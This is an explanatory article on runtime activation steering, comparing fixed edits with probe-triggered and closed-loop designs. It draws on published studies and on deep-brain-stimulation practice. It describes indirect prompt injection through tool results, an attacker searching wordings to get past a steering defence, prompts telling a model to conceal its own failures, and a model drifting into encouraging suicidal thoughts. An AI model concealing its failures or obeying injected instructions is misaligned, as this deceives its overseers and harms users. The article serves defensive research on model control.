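# Closed-loop versus fixed interventions for controlling a model's behaviour at runtime

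## How runtime interventions, probes and feedback loops work

A runtime intervention changes what a language model does while it is generating text, without retraining it. The best-known technique, activation steering, edits the numbers the model computes between its input and its next word. Developers can leave such an edit on permanently, as a fixed intervention, or make it depend on a measurement of the model's internal state. A fixed intervention also alters replies that needed no correction. If the edit depends on a measurement, errors in the measurement lead to errors in the edit, and the system can become unstable if the measurement picks up the edit's own effects.

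Developers usually intervene at runtime for safety. They may want a model to refuse to help with a crime, or to stay level-headed with a user in distress, and may not trust training alone to achieve that. Neurologists and brain-implant engineers have faced much the same choice for longer, between constant settings and settings that follow an internal signal, so their experience is useful evidence.

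### Activations and steering vectors

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a result and combines it with its input. The list at a given layer is the token's activation at that layer. Anthropic describes such representations more loosely, as patterns of activity that inform how a model responds. Hermes 2 Pro, a fairly small open model, has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. After the last layer, the model predicts a next token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

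Researchers obtain a steering vector by contrast. They run the model on examples of the behaviour they want and on examples of the behaviour they don't want, average the activations in each set, and subtract. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, write the standard recipe as

v = μ(target) − μ(source),

where μ(target) is the mean activation over the wanted examples and μ(source) the mean over the unwanted ones. To build a vector for refusal, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, took 100 everyday instructions and paired each with 100 typical openings of a refusal or of a compliant answer. "Explain dark matter" appears once with "Sorry I can't" after it and once with "Sure! Let me". Whatever the two versions share, such as the topic, should largely cancel in the subtraction, and what remains points from compliance towards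 refusal. (Lee and colleagues used a close relative of the plain difference, which picks out the direction along which the paired examples vary most.)

The edit itself is one line of arithmetic:

h′ = h + strength × v.

Here h is the activation at the chosen layer and h′ is what the next layer receives instead. If each activation had only two numbers, h = (3, 1), v = (−1, 2) and a strength of 0.5 would give h′ = (2.5, 2). Strength is hard to set because a weak edit may do nothing and a strong one can make the text incoherent. Researchers usually find the layer and strength by trial and error.

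An edited activation feeds every later layer. It can also affect later tokens through the intermediate results the model stores for each token (its key-value cache). Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, point to both routes and warn that repeated edits can compound into "oversteering". An edit may also change the next token, which all later text builds on. In at least one setting, this last route matters most. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *REACT*, edited a single activation at the third token of a reasoning model's written deliberation. When they left the activation alone and swapped in the next token that the edit would have produced, they recovered about 98% of the edit's net safety gain. When they made the edit but forced the original next token, the gain was close to zero. By any of these routes, an intervention can affect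 measurements taken later in the same reply, so they partly reflect what it has already done.

### Probes, thresholds and the two errors

To make an edit depend on the model's state, something has to read the state. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input and scores how likely some condition is, for instance that the user is asking for help with a cyberattack. The linear probe is the simplest version:

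score = σ(w · h + b).

The term w · h multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight and sums the results. The constant b is added to this sum, and σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. Researchers fit w and b on labelled examples, and to score a whole prompt they can average over its tokens. Probes need little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) reports that this kind of work informed the misuse probes that Google now runs on its Gemini models. A steering vector can also serve as w, because its dot product with an activation measures how far the activation already lies in the vector's direction.

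The intervention starts when the probe's score rises above a threshold, and otherwise the model runs unchanged. A harmless state that scores above the threshold causes a false trigger, while a risky state that scores below it is a miss. Benign prompts that sound harmful are a common source of false triggers. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of such prompts.

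Raising the threshold reduces false triggers but increases misses, and lowering it does the reverse. The pair of error rates at the chosen threshold is the probe's operating point. Choosing one requires judging how much each kind of error matters, and teams do this differently. Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of the two error rates, with more weight on false triggers. Zhang and colleagues instead capped false triggers at 5% on a development set and chose the threshold within that cap that caught the most harmful requests. Their probe fired on 4.67% of 500 new benign instructions, which was within the cap.

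Much of the literature reports a different number, the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen risky case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It measures ranking and involves no threshold, which limits what it can tell anyone about a deployed trigger. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives an extreme case from a benchmark for AI agents: a monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 detected none of 38 risky cases at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. (Gao had set 40 risky cases as the minimum for a firm conclusion, so the zero is suggestive rather than precise.)

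### Four designs that share one formula

Nearly every intervention of this kind fits the form h′ = h + s × v, where s is the strength at a given token. The designs differ in what sets s.

In a fixed intervention nothing does. The developer picks a value once, and the software applies it to every token of every reply.

An edit triggered by the prompt depends on one reading. A probe scores the activations as the model processes the prompt, and if the score passes the threshold, the edit stays on for the whole reply. Lee and colleagues' conditional activation steering works this way. REACT intervenes slightly later, at the third token of the model's reasoning, and makes only one edit. Both methods take the reading before the edit, so the reading cannot reflect the edit's effects.

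An edit triggered token by token repeats the reading at each token of the reply. The gate can simply turn the edit on or off, or it can scale it. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2025), a probe at each layer outputs a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the correction. Papers do not always distinguish this design from the prompt-triggered one. For example, Fereidouni and colleagues describe conditional activation steering as a token-level gate, although Lee and colleagues check their condition only on the first pass over the prompt.

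A closed-loop controller measures the model's state after its earlier edits have acted, then sets the next edit from the gap between that state and a target. In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) built one that keeps the size of the edit fixed and adjusts how often it happens. The probability of editing a token is the sum of a base rate, a multiple of the current gap and a multiple of a running average of recent gaps. The controller therefore makes little correction for a brief dip and more for a sustained slide. The measurement can also come from outside the model. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies the idea to models that control robots, where the target might be twice the initial height and the edit depends on the remaining distance.

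Sleep researchers have had to untangle the same vocabulary. Some of them play sounds or pass weak currents to a sleeper to improve sleep, and Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep Modulation*, sort the devices into four categories. One category only monitors. Another stimulates on a preset plan with no monitoring, like pink noise at constant intensity all night. Another waits for a particular sleep state and then delivers a preset stimulus that ignores all later readings. Only devices that go on measuring and adjusting count as closed-loop, and Liu and colleagues write their rule in the notation of control theory:

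u(t) = K[r(t) − y(t)],

where r is the desired state, y the measured state, K the controller's rule and u the stimulation. Every closed-loop system is therefore state-dependent, but a state-dependent system need not be closed-loop. The device that waits for a sleep state and then plays a fixed sound is the counterpart of a prompt-triggered edit, and Liu and colleagues classify it as open-loop. By this standard closed loops are rare: they cite a review of 148 sleep-stimulation studies that found only 20.

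### One conversation under each design

A short conversation illustrates the differences. A user asks a chatbot for help with an email to her landlord. In her next message, she says she has stopped sleeping and no longer sees her friends. Then she writes that the chatbot is the only one who understands her and that it should stop talking like an assistant. Finally, she asks for a shorter version of the email.

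Suppose a probe scores, from 0 to 1, how far the model has moved from its normal assistant behaviour, and that without any edit the scores at the start of the four replies would be 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.4. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a kind of drift that has been observed in real models. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) found that bounded tasks keep models in their usual persona, while emotional disclosures and pressure to reflect on their own nature pull them away from it. In one of the paper's simulated conversations, Llama 3.3 70B drifted turn by turn until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. The researchers mitigated this by holding the model's activations within a normal range (activation capping).

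In this example, the threshold is 0.5 and full strength is 1. The closed loop has a target of 0.2 and applies a strength of twice the amount by which the score exceeds the target, or zero if the score is below it. An edit at full strength lowers the score at the next reply by 0.3, and weaker edits lower it proportionally less.

| Design | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
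| Score without any edit | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Strength, fixed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Strength, triggered once by the opening prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Strength, triggered token by token | 0 | 0 | 1 while the score exceeds 0.5 | 0 |
| Strength, closed loop | 0 | 0.2 | 0.68 | 0 |

The fixed edit applies at full strength to the dangerous reply, but also to the replies to two requests about an email. The prompt trigger checks only the harmless opening message, so it misses everything that follows. A version that rechecked at each new message would catch the third. The token-by-token trigger acts only in the third reply, where it may switch on and off as the score crosses 0.5.

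The closed loop starts earlier and more gently. Its small edit in the second reply lowers the third score from 0.6 to 0.54, so the controller sets the strength to 0.68. The stronger edit lowers the fourth score from 0.4 to just under 0.2, and the controller switches off. A rule that used the unedited score of 0.4 would have kept steering at a strength of 0.4, even though the previous edit had already corrected the drift.

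The border between a token-by-token trigger and a closed loop is blurry in practice. Eshraghi and colleagues note that any gate driven by the model's own state forms a feedback loop, and that such loops can oscillate or drift. A trigger that reads the tokens of a reply is reading text that its own edits helped to produce. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues observe a version of this within a single pass: higher layers receive activations that lower layers have already steered, score them as less risky, and steer them less. On a strict definition, many token-by-token triggers are closed loops, although nobody designed them as such and they have no target and make no deliberate use of the response. The term "feedback controller" is also used loosely. In *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, Nguyen and Vu (2025) describe popular steering methods as already being simple feedback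 controllers.

A token-by-token trigger can also fire so often that it acts almost like a fixed edit. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a probe for wrong medical answers was trained only on the activations of final tokens. When applied to every token during generation, it signalled a probable error on 93% of them, and a much stricter threshold still left the edit on for 61%. It is hard to know how much a triggered design differs from a fixed edit without measuring how often the trigger fires.

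### Brain stimulation and brain-computer interfaces

Deep brain stimulation (DBS) treats Parkinson's disease and some other disorders with electrical pulses from electrodes surgically implanted deep in the brain. In continuous DBS, a clinician chooses the amplitude, timing and location of the pulses at an appointment, and the settings stay fixed until someone changes them. In adaptive DBS, the implant also records brain activity and adjusts the amplitude in response. The usual control signal is beta power, the strength of activity between 13 and 30 Hz. *Principles of Physiological Closed-Loop Controllers in Neuromodulation* (Marks, van Rheede and colleagues, 2025) describes the general scheme, in which the device compares its signal with a setpoint, changes the dose within limits set by the clinician, and switches to a fallback setting if the readings look wrong. The paper also distinguishes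 reactive signals, which stimulation is expected to change, from predictive signals, which it is not. Beta power tends to fall as stimulation rises, so a device that follows it forms a closed loop. A device that changes its amplitude when the patient lies down does not, because the pulses do not alter posture. Nor does a probe that reads only the prompt, because the intervention does not alter the prompt. DBS is informative because clinicians have used both designs on the same disease and compared them in trials, where the signal is noisy and a wrong dose has real consequences.

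A brain-computer interface lets a paralysed person move a cursor or a robotic arm by intending to. Electrodes record neural activity, and an algorithm called a decoder turns it into an intended movement or word. *Neural Decoding for Intracortical Brain–Computer Interfaces* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes implants with up to 100 recording channels, whose decoders often work from counts of neural firing in windows of 30 to 100 milliseconds. A decoder corresponds to a probe, and Lee and colleagues liken conditional steering to a brain-computer interface for language models. The parallel covers only the reading side, since these decoders do not stimulate the brain, and "closed-loop" in this field usually means that the user gets feedback from the device and can correct it. A decoder with fixed settings may stop fitting the signals when electrodes shift slightly or break, or when neurons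 drop out of the recording, so engineers have long had to choose between leaving it alone and recalibrating it, in some studies every three to four hours. A language model with frozen weights has no electrodes to shift, but a probe on it can still lose accuracy when users bring new kinds of input, when the developer releases a new version, or when the intervention itself changes the activations that the probe learned to read.

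## The case for interventions that are always on

A fixed intervention has no probe, so it cannot stop working because a probe has lost accuracy. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) makes this argument most directly. A defence that depends on a detector fails open, meaning that nothing stops an attack the detector misses. CounterSteer is a detector-free defence against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent will later read. It subtracts a constant vector, fitted to represent "treat this as an instruction", from the activation of every token that a tool returns, whether or not the text looks suspicious, so the attacker has no detector to evade.

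Russinovich tested this defence on five open models with 8 to 106 billion parameters. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents, attacks succeeded in 10% to 49% of cases without the defence and in 0.6% to 7.9% with it. The agents kept 93% to 100% of their success rate on ordinary tasks.

An edit that is always on can still fail. Russinovich notes that its strength acts as a sensitivity setting, and that some mildly worded injections fall below it and succeed. Each model also needs its own vector, so a vector can go out of date. But the vector is the only fitted part to maintain in a fixed design, while a triggered design also has a probe and a threshold. Work on brain implants offers other reasons to keep settings constant. Some engineers argue that a user's brain can learn to work with a decoder that never changes, and adaptive stimulators fall back on a preset setting.

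### One system to test

A second argument is an inference from the arithmetic and not a published finding. Adding the same vector to every token at some layer is equivalent to changing a constant in that layer, so the steered model is just a slightly different model. Whatever a developer measures on it before release is a measurement of what users will get. A triggered system is more like two models with a switch between them. If the probe rarely fires on the test set, the results tell the developer little about the steered model, and if the developer forces the edit on, they don't show how often users will meet it. (Users may of course bring inputs unlike any in the tests, but that is true of every model.)

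Standard exams can miss the side effects of an intervention that is not always on. CounterSteer, for example, applies its edit only to text from tools. Standard exams contain no such text, so the models answered them exactly as they would have without the defence. Russinovich had to put the questions inside tool results to measure the side effects. On the open model gpt-oss-20b, accuracy on school mathematics held steady, but accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 10.8 percentage points and adherence to detailed instructions by 15.2. The ordinary exams would have revealed losses like these if the edit had applied to every token.

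### States that nobody trained a probe on

A probe is reliable only in conditions that resemble its training examples. A fixed edit doesn't depend on detecting a condition, so it might also help in situations that nobody foresaw.

Russinovich's results on a subtler attack, in which the agent makes a legitimate tool call but fills in one detail as the attacker wants, give some evidence for this. Probes that read the prompt were close to chance at predicting which of these attacks the model would obey, with an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.53. The fixed edit still cut the attack's success by more than 80% in held-out tests on the two models that Russinovich studied most. It was less effective against a more determined attacker who searched over different wordings, and in 13 of 18 cases the search found at least one that worked. So the edit gave partial protection where a trigger that read the prompt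 would have performed close to chance. A later trigger might have done better, because the model's decision became readable (AUROC of 0.82 to 0.90) as it wrote out the corrupted detail.

An always-on vector can protect only against harms related to the trait it controls. A vector for honesty will probably do little about an unforeseen harm that involves no dishonesty.

### Adding a direction and removing one

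Fixed edits mostly take one of two forms. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, trace activation addition to work by Turner and colleagues in 2023, and directional ablation to work by Arditi and colleagues in 2024. If d is a steering vector scaled to length 1, the two edits are:

addition: h′ = h + strength × d

ablation: h′ = h − (d · h) d

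Ablating a direction d subtracts the amount of d in the activation h, which is d · h. Suppose d = (0.6, 0.8) represents an unwanted tendency, and the developer either adds d at a strength of −2 or ablates it. Token A's activation contains a lot of d, and token B's contains none.

| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Original activation | (3, 1) | (4, −3) |
| Amount along d | 2.6 | 0 |
| After addition at strength −2 | (1.8, −0.6) | (2.8, −4.6) |
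| Amount along d | 0.6 | −2 |
| After ablation | (1.44, −1.08) | (4, −3) |
| Amount along d | 0 | 0 |

Addition moves both tokens equally far. It leaves some of the tendency in A and pushes B, which needed no correction, far in the opposite direction. Ablation removes the tendency from A and leaves B unchanged. It is still a fixed intervention, because it applies the same rule to every token and has no threshold. The developer also doesn't have to choose a strength. However, Nguyen and colleagues point out that ablation can only remove a tendency. A developer who wants more honesty or compassion has to add something.

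A fixed edit does not have to cover the whole text. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes prefix steering, which applies a constant strength to the first few tokens and then stops. The schedule depends on the token count, not on the model's state.

### How developers choose a strength

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out how steering strength affects a simplified language model, then tested the predictions on eleven real ones. As strength rises, the target concept becomes more likely in the output, following an S-shaped curve. The probabilities of most tokens rise, peak and then fall, with tokens unrelated to the target peaking earlier. This suggests a useful middle range, in which target tokens are becoming more likely while the output still has some variety.

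Steering has little effect at low strengths, but at high strengths the edit outweighs everything else in the activation, and the model makes the same prediction whatever the prompt. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered towards "evil" at a strength of 200, the most likely next tokens included "horrifying", "destruction" and "murderous".

They also proved, for the simplified model, that steering always has some cost. For small strengths,

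extra prediction error ≈ c × strength²,

where c depends on the vector and the text and is never negative. The reason is fairly intuitive. The theory assumes a model that has fitted its training data perfectly, so its error is already at a minimum and a small step in any direction can only raise it, slowly at first. Doubling a small strength roughly quadruples the cost. On a million tokens of web text, the real models showed the same U-shaped curve around zero. For the fixed design this is good news as long as a weak edit is enough to change the behaviour.

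Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest choosing the strength in two steps, first finding the largest value that doesn't make the output degenerate, then searching below it for the value that best brings out the target within a set limit on lost quality. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) uses a cruder method. For each validation example, it starts at a strength of 15 and lowers it one at a time until the model stops repeating itself, then uses the average across examples. An average will usually be too high for some examples and lower than necessary for others, a weakness of any single setting. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that the best strength varies with the prompt, which they consider a reason to adapt it.

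For some behaviours, there may be no strength that works well. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (Bas and Novak, 2025) cites earlier work in which some concepts were "anti-steerable", meaning that the steering vector had the opposite of its intended effect.

### A fixed edit for honesty and compassion

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tested how well a fixed edit works in free-form conversation. They gave Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B malicious system prompts, the hidden instructions that set up a conversation. Some prompts told the model to conceal its own failure, such as missing a security flaw in a code review. Others made it cold towards people in distress. The researchers built each steering vector from 50 training scenarios, then tested honesty on 112 new ones and compassion on 40. Another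 language model scored the replies from 0 to 100.

One study compared a fixed edit with two edits that act on a token only when its activation falls on the wrong side of a boundary. One of these two moves the activation to a set target, and the other reflects it across the boundary. Each method used the layer and strength that scored highest while keeping the text about as coherent as normal.

| | Honesty, Llama | Compassion, Llama | Honesty, Qwen | Compassion, Qwen |
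|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal prompt, no edit | 93 | 81 | 94 | 83 |
| Malicious prompt, no edit | 24 | 25 | 31 | 20 |
| Malicious prompt, fixed edit | 75 | 78 | 80 | 71 |
| Malicious prompt, triggered edit to a target | 77 | 75 | 66 | 77 |
| Malicious prompt, triggered edit by reflection | 62 | 71 | 54 | 78 |

The fixed edit reversed most of the malicious prompt's effect, and on Qwen it restored more honesty than either triggered edit. Unsteered Llama scored 82.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The fixed edit, however, lowered that score by about 13 points when steering for honesty and 7 when steering for compassion, while the reflecting edit lowered it by about 3 points and almost nothing, respectively. The other triggered edit lowered it by 16 points when steering for honesty, because many ordinary tokens fell on the wrong side of its boundary and triggered it. In ten-turn conversations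 about distress, the fixed edit also increased repeated four-word sequences from about 4% to 18% of each Llama reply.

The strengths used probably explain much of this. In these experiments, a strength of 1 moves an activation by the average gap between good and bad behaviour. The chosen strength for honesty on Llama was 4, so the edit moved every token's activation by four times that gap, even when the token was already honest. There was also little room for error, because at a strength of 4 or more, compassionate replies grew from about 360 tokens to 1,000, and at high strengths MMLU accuracy fell below the 25% expected from guessing.

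Herbster and colleagues also measured delay and found that doing without a detector saved no computing time. Llama took 60.6 milliseconds per token with the fixed edit, 60.8 and 61.3 with the triggered ones, and 60.9 with no edit, differences that the researchers attribute to noise. When the edit starts within the conversation matters much more. Honesty on Llama reached 75 when the fixed edit covered both the prompt and the reply, but 38 when it covered only the reply. Herbster and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but it seems to follow that a trigger that fires only after the model has read the whole prompt may start the edit too late, unless the system then processes the prompt again with the edit on. A fixed edit avoids this problem, as does a trigger that checks each token of the prompt as the model reads it.

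The results are more mixed on unforeseen states. The same honesty vector raised Llama's score from 53.6% to 77.1% on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, so a fixed edit built from one kind of dishonesty also worked on others. But the triggered edits reached 81.2% and 75.5%, so their boundary carried over about as well. Herbster and colleagues used only the triggered edits in their remaining tests of this kind, such as a social deception game.

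### Harm to unrelated behaviour

The main objection to a fixed edit is that it changes behaviour nobody wanted to change, on every input. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how common this is. They built steering vectors for 67 behaviours, from concision to the detection of harmful intent, on each of Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. About 50 vectors per model reliably changed their target behaviour. The researchers applied each vector to every token at five strengths, collected 20 replies to each of 96 prompts, and had another language model score every reply from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

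Between 33% and 50% of the pairs tested showed a statistically significant side effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects per vector. Most were modest. The median side effect moved the score by 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of usable strengths, so a weaker setting would have smaller effects. Random vectors moved scores by only about 0.007, which suggests that the side effects come from the particular direction and not from disturbance in general. Side effects varied widely. On Gemma-3-4B, steering for initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering for the detection of harmful intent changed 9. A trade-off between elaborate and terse replies accounted for about 64% of the variation.

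Ong and colleagues found that similarity between vectors, which developers often use to check for side effects, explains at most 23% of the variation in those effects. One reason is that two vectors have a single similarity score, even when steering with each has a different effect on the behaviour the other targets. On Gemma-3-4B, steering for thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering for disclosure made it less thorough. Even a vector that looks unrelated to refusal may therefore change how often a model refuses.

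Ong and colleagues then tried to forecast side effects without steering at all. From ordinary replies, they fitted a linear map W that predicts how activations at the steered layer carry through to a later one, and a probe r for each behaviour at the later layer. The forecast is

predicted effect on a behaviour = r · (W v).

The forecast carries the steering vector forward and measures how far it points towards the behaviour. Among the tenth of cases with the largest predicted effects, it got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, against 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. It was worse at predicting the size of effects. Knowing which behaviours tend to change under any steering was a better way to identify the largest effects, though that requires measurements from other vectors.

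A forecast that gets the direction wrong in a quarter to a third of its most prominent cases can help a developer decide what to test first, but it can't replace the test. The full test is practical for a single fixed edit. The whole study took about 128,000 replies per model, but testing one vector took only 1,920 (96 prompts times 20 replies). Because a fixed edit treats every input alike, its developer can measure its side effects before release and decide whether they are acceptable.

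### Looking for the least disruptive edit

Measuring the harm doesn't reduce it. Nguyen and colleagues propose a method that might, called COAST. They start from the observation that some directions in activation space matter more than others, because ordinary text makes heavier use of them. Activation addition ignores this. COAST fixes how closely the edited activation must point along the steering direction d, then looks for the edited activation x that does the least damage elsewhere:

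minimise (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h), subject to d · x = target and length of x = length of h.

All activations here have length 1, so the target is a number between −1 and 1. The matrix Σ, which the researchers estimate from ordinary text, penalizes changes more strongly along heavily used directions.

Suppose h = (0, 0.6, 0.8), d is the first coordinate, and the target is 0.6. Slerp, the simplest edit that preserves length, turns h straight towards d and shrinks the other coordinates in proportion, which gives (0.6, 0.48, 0.64). If a change to the second coordinate does ten times as much damage as the same change to the third, COAST changes the second less and gives about (0.6, 0.57, 0.56). Excluding the change along d, which is the same for both, the damage is 0.17 with Slerp and 0.07 with COAST.

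Nguyen and colleagues tested COAST on four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They steered the models away from refusing harmful requests, an effect that is easy to measure, and measured accuracy on six short benchmarks. For the same steering effect, COAST kept up to 20% more accuracy than activation addition, and it slowed the models by only 0.9% to 4%. Its damage score closely tracked lost accuracy on the one model where they checked.

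COAST, however, was barely more accurate than Slerp. Average accuracy was 65.7% against 66.0% on Llama-3.1-8B and 72.2% against 71.9% on Gemma-2-9B, with equally small gaps on the other two models. Slerp also keeps the activation's length constant but treats all directions alike. Most of the improvement over activation addition therefore seems to come from preserving length, and little from the weighting that distinguishes COAST. A developer could get most of the benefit from Slerp, which is simpler.

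This answers part of the objection. The loss of general ability, which was severe for the fixed edit in Herbster and colleagues' experiments, looks largely avoidable in the cases that Nguyen and colleagues tested. But Nguyen and colleagues scored benchmark accuracy, not behaviours such as thoroughness or candour about uncertainty, so their results don't show whether the side effects that Ong and colleagues measured can also be avoided. Some of those effects may be hard to remove with any edit. COAST requires a set amount of movement along d, so a behaviour whose direction overlaps with d will also move unless the method offsets the change elsewhere, making something else worse.

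## The case for interventions triggered by a probe

Most chatbot replies need no correction, so a fixed edit mostly alters replies that were already fine. As a made-up example, suppose that 1 in 100 requests is harmful, and that a probe fires on 5% of harmless requests and misses 10% of harmful ones. Out of 10,000 requests, a fixed edit would alter the replies to all 9,900 harmless ones. An edit triggered by the probe would alter only 495 of those replies, but it would leave the replies to 10 harmful requests unedited.

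A second argument is that a triggered edit can be stronger than a fixed one. A fixed edit affects everyone, so its developer has to keep it weak enough for ordinary users to tolerate. Luo, Wei and Zhao argue in *Detecting What Queries Seek* (2026) that this limits how well fixed defences work. If a precise trigger keeps the edit away from harmless requests, the edit can be as strong as the harmful ones require.

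### How conditional activation steering works

Lee and colleagues' conditional activation steering (CAST) uses two vectors. The behaviour vector is an ordinary steering vector for refusal, and the condition vector represents the kind of prompt that should trigger it.

To build the condition vector, Lee and colleagues had a language model write 90 harmful prompts for each of 45 categories of harm, 4,050 in all, and paired each with a random harmless instruction. At each layer, they averaged the activations over all the tokens of each prompt. The layer's condition vector c is the direction along which these averages varied most across the harmful and harmless prompts.

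When a new prompt arrives, the system compares its activation h with c:

similarity = cosine of the angle between h and the projection of h onto c.

The projection is the part of h that lies along c. If h = (3, 4) and c = (1, 0), the projection is (3, 0) and the similarity is 0.6. (In practice, Lee and colleagues first squash the projection's values, which makes the scores more predictable.)

A search then tries combinations of layer, threshold and direction of comparison, and keeps the one with the highest F1 score on the training prompts:

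F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false triggers + misses),

where a hit is a harmful prompt on which the trigger fires. The winning settings differ greatly between models. On Hermes 2 Pro, the trigger fires when the similarity at layer 7 is below 0.048, and on Zephyr when the similarity at layer 2 is above 0.558. Harmful prompts can fall on either side because the score only measures how closely an activation lines up with c, so a developer can't carry a threshold from one model to another. F1 also depends on the mix of prompts, and half of these were harmful. On realistic traffic, where harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones, the same search would probably choose a stricter threshold.

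If the trigger fires on Hermes 2 Pro, the system adds the refusal vector at layers 15 and 17 to 24, with a strength of 1.7.

### Refusal rates with and without the condition

Lee and colleagues tested seven models on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new harmless ones. The table gives the percentage that each model refused with no edit, with the refusal vector always on, and with CAST.

| Model | Harmful: none | Harmful: fixed | Harmful: CAST | Harmless: none | Harmless: fixed | Harmless: CAST |
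|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
| Danube 3 | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1 | 93.3 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 89.6 | 6.0 |
| Zephyr Beta | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 80.6 | 3.2 |
| NeuralDaredevil | 25.8 | 99.1 | 83.3 | 2.4 | 98.6 | 3.0 |

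On six of the seven models, the condition lowered the refusal rate on harmful prompts by 7 to 16 percentage points, but it also removed nearly all of the refusals of harmless prompts that the fixed edit caused. For comparison, Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had trained to be safe, refused 76.2% of the same harmful prompts and 2% of the harmless ones.

The comparison favours CAST. Nobody would deploy a model that refuses 90% of harmless requests, so the realistic alternative was a weaker fixed edit, which Lee and colleagues didn't test. (*PatchBench* (2026), an independent comparison, also gives both designs the same strength, but at a level chosen to keep the fixed edit's replies meaningful.) The harmless prompts, such as a request to name two countries that use the euro, were also easy to recognise. The table does show that a single reading of the prompt can separate clearly harmful requests from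 clearly harmless ones well enough to control an edit.

A developer can also reverse the comparison, for example by building a condition vector for health questions and having the model refuse everything that does not match it. This worked even on types of request not used to build the vector, such as gambling and malware, although it worked better for some permitted topics than for others. It partly answers Russinovich's objection that detectors fail open, because the model now refuses unfamiliar requests, but it only suits products with a narrow purpose.

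### Scaling the edit token by token

Unlike CAST, Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering (DSAS), from Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, sets the strength separately at each token and layer:

h′ = (1 − g) × h + g × T(h).

T(h) is the activation after any steering method the developer chooses, and g is a linear probe's output, which ranges from 0 to 1. At g = 0 the activation is unchanged, and at g = 1 it receives the full edit. The researchers trained the probe at each layer on just 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences, using each sentence's average activation because they had no labels for individual tokens.

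The main test of DSAS compares methods at roughly equal damage, which is fairer than comparing them at equal strength. Each method was set to the strength that reduced toxicity most without lowering accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, by more than 3% or raising perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) on Wikipedia text by more than 5%. The fixed edit below is activation addition, and DSAS applies the same edit through its gate.

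| Toxicity of replies (%) | No edit | Fixed edit | Fixed edit with DSAS gate | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 25.5 | 13.7 | 8.6 | 11.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 14.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.4 | 14.2 | 9.8 | 11.1 |

The gate reduced toxicity on all three models, and also when combined with two other steering methods. This is better evidence than CAST's own results that applying an edit selectively lets a developer make it stronger. But on Gemma, CAST left about three times as much toxicity as the fixed edit, so adding a trigger does not guarantee a better trade-off.

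Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found a similar advantage when they steered models towards admitting ignorance. When the gated and fixed edits lost equally many correct answers, the gated edit turned more uncertain errors into abstentions on all three models tested, although the margin was large on only one.

DSAS usually needs a higher nominal strength than a fixed edit. A toxic sentence contains many ordinary words, so the average activations of toxic and harmless sentences are closer together than those of toxic and harmless tokens. On Gemma, the gap between tokens was 2.84 times the gap between sentences, so an edit sized to the sentence gap moves a toxic token only about a third of the way to the harmless average.

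The limits on damage cover only Wikipedia text and exam questions, where the gate should stay mostly closed, so they don't measure the quality of replies when it opens. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues illustrate this by steering Qwen away from bananas, a harmless stand-in for toxicity. With the gate, a story about an old man in a forest stayed sensible, whereas the fixed edit turned it into a programming question. But the gated continuation of a maths problem about a monkey and its bananas was nonsense about a text file. In these examples, the gate confined the damage to the inputs that triggered it. That may be acceptable if the alternative is abuse, but much less so if the user is in distress and needs a coherent reply.

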